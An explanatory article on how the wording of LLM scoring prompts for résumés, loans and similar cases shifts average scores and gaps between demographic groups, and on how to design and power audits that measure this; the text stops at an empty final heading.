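# How the wording of LLM scoring prompts changes average scores and fairness between groups

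## Scoring prompts and how their fairness is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by continuing its input. An employer, lender or school can use one to score people by giving it a résumé, loan application or essay along with instructions, then taking a number or a decision from the reply. The scoring prompt is the entire input, including the applicant's document. Whoever writes the instructions chooses the criteria, scale and tone, and those choices can affect some groups of applicants more than others.

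New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

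### The parts of a scoring prompt

The table breaks an invented prompt for a billing clerk job into its parts. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the complete text the model receives.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System instruction | You assist the personnel office of a regional hospital group. Judge applicants only on the documents supplied. |
| Role | Act as an experienced recruiter. |
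| Criteria | Rate this applicant for the post of billing clerk. Weigh accuracy with figures, relevant experience and clear writing. |
| Scale | Use whole numbers from 0 (unsuitable) to 100 (outstanding). |
| Answer format | Reply with the number only. |
| Inserted case | Laura Bennett. Two years as accounts assistant at a dental practice. Certificate in bookkeeping. Volunteer treasurer of a swimming club. |

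The system instruction comes before the request and sets general rules, and it usually includes the role. Everything above the last row makes up the prompt template, which stays the same for every applicant.

Researchers' own prompts vary in how much information they give the model and what kind of answer they ask for. Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a human-resources manager, gave it a job posting and a candidate profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone interview. They gave no criteria. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, gave the model the requirements of a teaching post, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They asked for a prose summary of the candidate's qualifications, then ratings from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism, fit and the overall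 hiring recommendation. The summary was meant to improve the ratings, since a model that first writes out an assessment tends to give better answers.

All of this text affects the score because an LLM uses the entire prompt to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. It has no separate scoring unit or fixed rubric. For Laura Bennett, "75" might get a probability of 40%, "70" 35% and "80" 15%. The software then either draws from those probabilities or, at a setting called temperature zero, picks the most likely option. Changing any word in the prompt changes the probabilities, usually only slightly, but a slight change is enough to switch the score when two answers are nearly tied.

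Details unrelated to merit can affect which candidate a model picks. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two comparable CVs and asked them to pick the better candidate. The models picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after one candidate's name raised that candidate's selection rate to 53.0%.

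### The matched-pair experiment

Suppose an employer finds that women average 74 on the billing clerk prompt and men 71. The model may be responding to gender, or the women who applied may have had more bookkeeping experience. Gaebler and colleagues faced the same problem when they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score 801 real applicants to a Texas school district. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than White applicants. When the researchers lowered the passing rating to 4, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 the groups passed at nearly the same rate. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not use them to separate bias in the model from differences between the applicants.

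Matched pairs rule out the second explanation. The tester makes two versions of one case that differ only in a signal of group membership. In the example, "Laura Bennett" becomes "Daniel Bennett". If the scores differ consistently across many such pairs, the name caused the difference.

Social scientists and government agencies have used this method, called a correspondence experiment, for at least fifty years to study discrimination in hiring, housing and other fields. In the best-known one, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names drew 50% more calls from employers than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American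 companies. Their 2022 paper reported a gap within employers of 1.6 percentage points, again in favour of White names.

The same experiment costs less with an LLM, and the tester can show one evaluator both versions of the application, which would reveal the test to a human recruiter. Gaebler and colleagues turned each real application into eight, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. To check that the models picked up on these changes, they had them state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than White ones.

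The experiment measures the effect of the signal, and a name signals more than race or gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of fairness tests for LLMs that make decisions, cautions that the names common in audits also hint at social class. According to a literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared different signals for the same groups over 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal.

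A matched pair also doesn't show whether a score is valid. A model that gave every applicant 70 would pass the test but be useless for hiring. Gaebler and colleagues did not try to establish how well their ratings reflected qualifications, reporting only that, on informal inspection, the top-rated candidates tended to have more experience and more polished answers. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, recommends auditing hiring tools for competence as well as bias. Testing validity requires separate evidence, such as agreement with expert raters or later job performance.

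### An audit built on one prompt

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the largest early audit of this kind, used a single prompt to have five models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models, all now several generations old, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b.

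The study used a variation on the matched-pair design. According to its preprint (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the researchers collected 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and recombined the work histories, education and skills at random. They then gave each new résumé a random name that signalled a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man. The résumés were not matched one to one, but with so many of them the four groups had equal qualifications on average, so any difference in average scores had to come from the names. The prompt gave little more than the job title and called for a score from 0 to 100.

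GPT-3.5 gave women 0.45 points more than men. It gave White candidates only 0.07 points more than Black candidates, because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. White women scored 0.22 points higher than White men. An audit that reported race and gender only separately would have almost entirely missed the penalty for Black men.

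Differences in average scores of a fraction of a point on a 100-point scale can affect who is accepted. GPT-3.5 mostly gave multiples of five, so a small difference in the average means that a few candidates' scores moved by a full five points, which can take them across a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

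Across all five models, the differences in hiring probability ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points. The researchers' own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that every model scored women higher. The published abstract attributes the penalty for Black men to "many" models, not all.

An and colleagues mostly used one prompt, but as a check on GPT-3.5 they also added a real job advertisement to it, once with an equal-opportunity statement and once without. The pattern held, which supports their finding, but they did not design the check to measure how much wording can change a score.

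### Why audits disagree

Other audits have found different results. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a strong preference for White-associated names. These names were favored in 85.1% of tests, and Black-associated names in 8.6%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. However, the study tested embedding models, which match résumés to job descriptions by numerical similarity and do not answer a scoring prompt.

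The model's age is one possible explanation. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 matched pairs of Black and White applicants through each of fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using the same yes-or-no prompt. The table shows six of these models. A positive gap favours White or male applicants, and a negative gap favours Black or female applicants.

| Model | Release | Share of "yes" in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
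|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White or male applicants. Every later model either showed no clear gap or leaned the other way. However, GPT-3.5-turbo is the only earlier model in the comparison, and it accepted 91% of applicants, so its gap concerns only the few it rejected.

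Gao and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and social norms. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues offer the same hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their study. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested it directly in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026). They compared how ten models, before and after post-training, chose between two candidates whose résumés explicitly stated their gender, race and disability status. Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large. Part of that growth came from the models responding more strongly to differences between candidates in general. Before post-training they barely distinguished strong candidates from weak ones, and afterwards they gave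 qualifications three to five times as much weight. Across all 20 post-trained models in the study, women were selected 13% more often than comparable men, Black candidates 8% more often than comparable White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than comparable candidates without disabilities.

In many recent audits, LLMs favored women. In Rozado's audit, 22 models chose the woman over the man in 56.9% of head-to-head comparisons. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese applications, five models on average scored women 0.16 points higher than identically qualified men.

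Model generation cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because audits of the same model also disagree. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test and women in An and colleagues' test. *JobFair* (2024), another résumé-scoring benchmark, also found GPT-3.5 biased against men. These studies used different prompts, answer formats and résumés, so they cannot show which difference reversed the result.

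The measured bias also depends on what the model is asked to output. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found that all five models tested gave salary estimates 1% to 3% higher for the male version of a résumé. Besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in descriptors, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and these accounted for a substantial part of the gap.

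Some audits find no significant differences. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage before collecting data, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also reviews their work.

### Two questions about wording

The effect of wording is clearest when only the prompt changes and the model and cases stay the same. Comparing separate audits can't isolate that effect because too much else differs between them. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) gives a first indication that the prompt can affect fairness between groups. With full information in the prompt, none of the six models tested treated male and female claimants significantly differently, but GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did under other prompt configurations.

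Rewording a scoring prompt can change the scores, and it can change them more for one group than for another. Suppose the employer adds "Be strict" to the billing clerk prompt. If every score falls by six points, fewer people clear a fixed cut-off, but the difference between women's and men's average scores stays the same. If women's scores fall by six points and men's by two, that difference changes by four points. The difference can also change when the overall average does not, as when there are equal numbers of women and men, and men's scores rise by two points while women's fall by two.

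In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the language of job postings in tests of six open-weight models. Postings that stressed agentic traits, such as assertiveness, lowered the recommendation scores of female candidates. Communal language, which stresses cooperation and care, partly reversed this penalty.

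## Measuring average scores and group gaps separately

An evaluator can separate the two effects of a new wording by scoring the same cases under the old and new prompts, then calculating two numbers for each prompt. M(p) is the mean score of all cases under prompt p. D(p) is the group gap, the mean score of one group minus the mean score of the other. For the billing clerk post, D(p) is women's mean minus men's, so a positive gap favours women. If the model's answers vary from run to run, each case's score is its average over several runs.

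Replacing prompt p with prompt p′ then produces:

- average shift = M(p′) − M(p)
- gap change = D(p′) − D(p)

When there are equal numbers of women and men, and the gap is the women's mean score minus the men's, the women's mean changes by the average shift plus half the change in the gap, and the men's mean changes by the average shift minus half the change in the gap. The average shift and the gap change are therefore enough to calculate how each group's mean moved, but neither can be calculated from the other.

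### The gap change in a regression

Researchers usually estimate the gap change with a regression, which also gives a margin of error that narrows as the number of cases grows:

score = a + b × Woman + c × New + d × (Woman × New) + error

"Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and "New" is 1 for the new prompt and 0 for the old. Under the old prompt, men average a and women a + b, so the gap is b. Under the new prompt, men average a + c and women a + b + c + d, so the gap is b + d. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves d, the coefficient on the interaction term ("Woman" times "New"). This coefficient measures how much the prompt's effect depends on the group.

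The coefficient c is the shift for men only. The average shift is c plus d times the share of women, or c + d/2 when the groups are equal in size.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) used a regression of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications by labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended an interest rate for every version, once under a baseline prompt and once under a prompt that added "You should use no bias in making this decision", giving 12,000 responses. The regression gave each loan its own intercept, so it compared only versions of the same application.

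Under the baseline prompt, Black applicants got rates 0.352 percentage points higher than white applicants. The coefficient on the new prompt was −0.107 and the interaction term was −0.214. White applicants' rates therefore fell by 0.107 points and Black applicants' by 0.321, which narrowed the gap to 0.138. The average shift was −0.214 points, twice what a reader would conclude from the prompt coefficient alone. (It matches the interaction term here only by coincidence.)

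### Four ways a prompt can move scores

The table shows four things that could happen to the billing clerk scores, assuming equal numbers of women and men.

| Effect of the new prompt | Women | Men | Mean | Gap | Average shift | Gap change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old prompt) | 74 | 71 | 72.5 | +3 | | |
| Every score falls by 6 | 68 | 65 | 66.5 | +3 | −6 | 0 |
| Every score moves halfway towards 70 | 72 | 70.5 | 71.25 | +1.5 | −1.25 | −1.5 |
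| Women fall by 2, men by 6 | 72 | 65 | 68.5 | +7 | −4 | +4 |
| Women fall by 3, men rise by 3 | 71 | 74 | 72.5 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

When a prompt moves every score halfway towards 70, the gap between group averages halves, even though the same rule applies to everyone and the applicants' ranking doesn't change. A prompt that stretches the scale widens the gap in the same way. To check for this, the evaluator can divide the gap by the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they spread. This ratio stays the same if the scale has only shrunk or stretched.

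In the last row, the gap reverses direction but remains 3 points. An evaluator who recorded only absolute values would report no change in either the mean or the gap. Absolute values can also hide differences between models. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12, so the two models would look similar without the signs.

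Several published measures give the size of a difference but not its direction. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) measures how much a model's use of gendered pronouns changes between prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that doesn't show which gender's pronouns became more common. *AgentFairBench* includes a spread, the highest score minus the lowest among six versions of one case that signal different races and genders. Swapping the group labels does not change this spread. It is also above zero when there is no bias, because random variation alone makes the six scores differ. With normally distributed noise, the average spread across six groups is 2.25 times the average difference between two runs of the same case. The benchmark's developers initially interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. Their corrected analysis also compares the average score of each group,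 and in four hiring tests it found a small but consistent pattern in which names signalling white men scored lowest.

Changing only the format of a prompt can make a measured bias nearly disappear. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) put questions from a bias benchmark to 13 models in 22 formats. The formats differed only in the layout of the answer options and in whether the model gave its answer or its reasoning first. On questions about sexual orientation, GLM 4.7 Flash had a bias score of −0.145 in one format and +0.005, barely above zero, in another, on a scale from −1 to 1. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores farthest from zero and nearest to it never had opposite signs. These were multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and applicant scores may behave differently.

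### The same score gap at a cut-off

Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the gap between the groups' average scores, but it can still change how the groups fare when an employer applies a cut-off. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 10 and the employer accepts everyone who gets 7 or more. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 7.0 in group A and 6.8 in group B.

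| Prompt | Group means | Pass rates | Difference in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point more lenient | 8.0 and 7.8 | 84.1% and 78.8% | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| Original | 7.0 and 6.8 | 50.0% and 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 1 point stricter | 6.0 and 5.8 | 15.9% and 11.5% | 4.4 | 0.73 |
| 2 points stricter | 5.0 and 4.8 | 2.3% and 1.4% | 0.9 | 0.61 |

The score gap is 0.2 points in every row. Making the prompt one point stricter shrinks the gap in pass rates from 7.9 to 4.4 points but lowers the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.73, so fairness appears to improve by one measure and worsen by the other. Scoring 0.2 points lower has the same effect as facing a cut-off 0.2 points higher. Many applicants fall within that 0.2-point band when the cut-off is near the middle of the distribution. Few do when it is far out in the tail, but they make up a larger share of those who pass.

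The choice of regression can produce the same disagreement. A linear regression on pass or fail measures differences in percentage points, and in this example it would show the gap narrowing. A logistic regression, which is common for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds, meaning the pass rate divided by the fail rate. Group B's odds go from 0.73 times group A's to 0.69 times, so the logistic interaction term would show the gap widening. Bowen and colleagues ran both regressions on their approval decisions and reached the same conclusion with both, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which one they used.

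If the employer instead takes a fixed number of top scorers, the uniform shift doesn't change who is selected. The 46% of applicants who scored at least 7 under the original prompt are the same people who score at least 6 under the stricter one. This holds only while the prompt preserves the ranking. LLMs often give round numbers, and a prompt that puts more applicants on the same score creates ties that the employer must break some other way. When the employer selects only from the very top, a group's average may also be the wrong measure. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) therefore reports both each group's average and how often the group receives the top score.

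Equal averages do not guarantee equal pass rates either. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) examined two measures that New York City proposed for tools that give scores. The first draft of the rules compared groups' mean scores, and a revised draft compared the share of each group scoring above the overall median. They constructed two groups that are equal on both measures, each averaging 50, but differ in spread. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, for instance, a cut-off of 40 passes 95% of the narrow group and 76% of the wide one, while a cut-off of 60 passes 5% and 24%.

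Filippi and colleagues found a similar problem in records of 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that accepted those scoring above 50. They made 20 comparisons between gender and ethnic groups, using ten machine-learning models. In four comparisons, the median-based ratio and the ratio at the company's real cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8, and in three of these the median-based ratio missed a disparity. They suggest calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off. An employer that already knows its cut-off can use that one.

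An employer that asks the model for a decision should measure the decisions themselves. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four open-weight models give the same résumés both a score from 0 to 100 and a verdict of shortlist or reject. The score cut-off that best reproduced the verdicts was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time.

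### Which measure suits which decision

The table applies the common measures to the cut-off example, subtracting group A from group B.

| Measure | Original prompt | Stricter prompt | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | −0.2 | −0.2 | People read the scores or add them to other marks |
| Standardised gap (score gap divided by standard deviation) | −0.2 | −0.2 | The employer ranks applicants, or the prompts spread scores differently |
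| Rate difference | −7.9 points | −4.4 points | A cut-off or a yes-or-no answer decides, and the question is how many people it affects |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.73 | An auditor or regulator compares selection rates |
| Error against a trusted score | Needs trusted scores | Needs trusted scores | The question is whether the scores are right for each group |

Standardised gaps are comparable only if they use the same standard deviation. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese study, reports women's advantage of 0.162 points as a standardised gap of 0.219. It divides by the standard deviation of the differences within matched pairs, about 0.74 points, rather than that of the scores. *AgentFairBench* divides by the variation between repeated runs of the same case, so a prompt that made the model more consistent would increase the standardised gap even if the gap in points stayed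 the same.

The impact ratio doesn't show which group is ahead. The most selected group's rate is always the denominator, so pass rates of 50% and 42% give 0.84 whichever group has the higher rate. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) avoids this by always using the privileged group's rate as the denominator, so the ratio rises above 1 when the other group is selected more often. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though smaller differences can also count. The stricter prompt in the example would bring the ratio below 0.8 without changing the score gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) requires a statistically significant difference as well as a ratio below 0.8. In its data from the assessment company pymetrics, the selection rates were 52.5% for Black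 applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

### Why equal scores do not mean equal accuracy

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that impact ratios are practical because an auditor can calculate them without knowing who was qualified. However, neither equal ratios nor matched pairs show that a model judges qualifications correctly.

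Suppose experienced recruiters have also scored the billing clerk applicants, and that their scores are trustworthy. Each model score is then the trusted score plus an error, and the same holds for the averages:

gap in model scores = gap in trusted scores + gap in errors

In a matched pair, the two versions have the same qualifications, so their trusted scores are equal. Any gap between the LLM's scores is an error caused by the name. Errors caused by anything else in the application affect both versions equally and cancel out.

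Among real applicants, those other errors may not cancel out. Suppose the recruiters give credit for unpaid bookkeeping, such as Laura Bennett's work as treasurer of a swimming club, but the model gives none and so scores each such applicant 10 points too low. Changing "Laura" to "Daniel" doesn't change the score, so the matched-pair gap is zero. But if 40% of the women and 10% of the men who apply have this kind of experience, the model underrates women by 4 points on average and men by 1.

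Roy and colleagues found that a model can pass a test for name bias and still judge résumés poorly. They detected no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, and other surnames. But when they removed required qualifications and asked the models to check for each one, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The average also hid large differences in both directions between individual names. After two qualifications were removed from one résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had started at 85. The researchers selected such cases afterwards, so they don't show how common these differences are.

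A model can also apply different scoring rules to different groups when the average gap between them is zero. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found no significant average effect of demographic signals on freelancers' scores, but the model penalised European women less for gaps in experience. This difference showed up in interaction terms between group and qualifications, whereas the regression above uses interaction terms between group and prompt.

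When trusted answers are available, an evaluator can compare the model's errors across groups. For scores, the evaluator averages the model's score minus the trusted score within each group. Overrating some people and underrating others can cancel out in that average, so the evaluator also averages the size of the errors. For decisions, the usual measure is the equal opportunity difference, the gap between groups in the share of qualified applicants whom the model accepts. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) reports accuracy by group for a small model, OpenThinker2-7B, that predicted people's incomes. The groups are imagined people asking the question, not the people being assessed. Another model had rephrased each question in the style it attributed to a Black or White man or woman. Accuracy was 75% for the Black male style, 70% for both White styles and 60% for the Black female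 style.

A scoring system can be accurate and still select groups at similar rates. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), every LLM tested had an impact ratio below 0.8 for at least one combination of race and gender. A comparison system called Match Score was the most accurate, and its impact ratios were all at least 0.906.

The trusted score also needs checking, for example against later outcomes, because human raters and past decisions may be biased. Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved mortgages to repayment records and found no significant difference in late payment between Black and white borrowers. When the prompt included the borrower's race, GPT-4 Turbo still recommended interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and loan sizes relative to property value.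 The repayment estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points against an overall late-payment rate of about 10%. It also covers only approved borrowers, so it cannot show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

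## Designing a test of a prompt change

A test that isolates the effect of a new wording has six steps.

1. Choose real cases like those the prompt will score, including many near the cut-off. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote résumés that met every mandatory requirement of the job. Most of the nine models they tested shortlisted all of them, which left no differences to measure.
2. Make matched versions of each case, using several names per group. If this involves rewriting, check that the facts survive. For a study of résumé style, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, ran automatic checks on 510 versions and discarded five.
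3. Write several paraphrases of the old prompt and of the new one before seeing any results.
4. Score every version of every case under every paraphrase, with one application per request.
5. Repeat each request, at the temperature the employer will use.
6. For each matched pair, subtract the gap under the old prompt from the gap under the new one, then average these changes over all pairs.

Suppose the old prompt scores an application 75 under the name Laura Bennett and 70 under the name Daniel Bennett, and the new prompt scores both versions 65. The gap for this pair goes from +5 to 0, so the gap change is −5, and the average shift is −7.5.

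Skipping step 4 can produce a false result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate applications from 1 to 5, then re-ran some of the hiring applications with reworded instructions. In the re-run, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. But in that subset, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White names. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the rewording changed the gap by only −0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.06.

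Repeated runs (step 5) reduce the effect of random variation in a model's answers on the average score, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where each answer is right or wrong and the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from differences between questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In this example, the variance at temperature zero stays at its single-run level however often each question is repeated, and the average score may change too.

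Adding cases usually reduces error more than repeating requests on the same cases. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways to allocate a fixed number of requests on a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using most of the requests for additional questions.

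### Scoring with and without the instruction

Tests of anti-bias instructions often lack a control, the same prompt without the instruction. Suppose women score 3 points higher than men when a prompt for a billing clerk job tells the model to ignore gender. Without that sentence, the gap might be 6 points, 3 points or 1 point, so the instruction might have halved the gap, left it unchanged or tripled it. Running only the prompt with the instruction would not show which of these had happened.

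The gap measured under an instruction alone therefore doesn't show whether the instruction had an effect. In the mortgage study by Bowen and colleagues, a gap remained when the prompt asked for no bias, but it was about 60% smaller than under the baseline prompt. If there is no gap under an instruction, there may have been none without it.

The two prompts should differ only in the instruction. If the employer adds an instruction and a new role at the same time, the test measures their combined effect. Separating the two effects requires four prompts: one with neither change, one with only the instruction, one with only the role, and one with both.

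### Several wordings for one idea

An employer who wants to know whether asking for strictness affects fairness could add "Be strict", "Apply a demanding standard" or "Do not be generous with points" to the scoring prompt. A test that uses only "Be strict" can't show whether its result comes from asking for strictness or from those particular words.

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that such differences can decide the result. They wrote twelve sentences telling a model to avoid stereotypes, varying whether the sentences named gender or occupation, began with words such as "Note that", or contained a negation. They tested the sentences on twelve models, now old, using multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer, Llama 2 13B Chat had a bias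 score of 4.06 without any such sentence, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its score was 1.03 with the best sentence and 5.25 with the worst. A researcher who tested only one sentence could have reported that instructions against stereotypes cut bias by three-quarters or that they increase it, depending on the sentence.

Paraphrases must still ask for the same thing. Messing requires them to keep the same task or criteria, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. A change to any of these needs its own comparison. For example, in *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao had models compare pairs of résumés. When they forbade ties, candidates from minority backgrounds appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as equal, and the disparity disappeared.

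### How many pairs a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of independent pairs, adapted to a gap change, is:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the gap change per pair / (change to detect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The variance must be estimated from earlier data. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese study, the differences within matched pairs had a standard deviation of 0.74 points on a 10-point scale. A gap change is the difference between two such differences. If they are independent, their variances add to 2 × 0.74², or about 1.10. Detecting a gap change of 0.05 points then requires 7.85 × 1.10 / 0.0025, or about 3,400 pairs per condition.

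| What the test should detect | Size (points) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in the Japanese study, under one prompt | 0.162 | about 160 |
| A prompt that halves that gap | 0.081 | about 1,300 per condition |
| A gap change | 0.10 | about 860 per condition |
| A smaller gap change | 0.05 | about 3,400 per condition |

Detecting that a prompt change has halved a gap takes eight times as many pairs as detecting the gap itself. The change is half the size of the original gap, which quadruples the number of pairs needed, and it is the difference between two uncertain estimates, which doubles that number. An audit with enough pairs to detect a gap may therefore have far too few to show whether a new prompt has reduced it by half.

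Using the same pairs under both prompts, as in step 4, can reduce the number of pairs needed. If a pair that favours women under the old prompt tends to do so under the new one, part of the variation cancels out. If the correlation between a pair's score differences under the two prompts is 0.5, the test needs half as many pairs, about 1,700 for a change of 0.05 points and 430 for 0.10. Assuming independence is the cautious choice until a pilot run provides an estimate of the correlation.

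A test needs 27,520 requests if it has 860 pairs, two versions of each application, two conditions, four paraphrases per condition and two runs.

### Shared cases, names and wordings

The formula applies to independent pairs. If an evaluator puts twelve pairs of names on the same résumé, the twelve results are likely to be similar because they share its content. If their gap changes have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as large as for independent pairs, so the test needs about 7,200 pairs, spread over 600 résumés, instead of 3,400. Miller found that accounting for this grouping, known as clustering, made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage.

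Scores also cluster by name. If one name happens to raise scores, it does so on every résumé that carries it, so adding résumés won't average the effect away. Researchers can account for clustering by both case and name with a mixed-effects regression that includes a random term for each case and each name pair. Vohra and Ravikiran did this and also repeated their analysis leaving out each name and each application in turn, since they had only five names per combination of race and gender and twelve base applications per field.

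Another option is to resample the data many times and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all paraphrases of a question together, because treating the paraphrases as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

The choice of wording adds uncertainty that more cases can't reduce. Suppose the group gap varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Even with unlimited cases, a test with one paraphrase per condition could reliably detect only gap changes of about 0.20 points or more. With four paraphrases per condition the limit is about 0.10, and with sixteen about 0.05. A test with a single paraphrase per condition also provides no way to estimate this variation, so its margin of error doesn't include it.

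In some published data, wording has little effect on the average result. Messing found accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings of a multiple-choice benchmark. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a study of simulated college admissions, found a variance of 0.00 to 0.06 between prompt wordings, compared with 0.14 to 0.54 between colleges. These figures describe overall accuracy and admission decisions. A wording that barely changes the average could still change the gap between groups, so the pilot run should directly estimate how much the gap varies between wordings.

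### Reading the result

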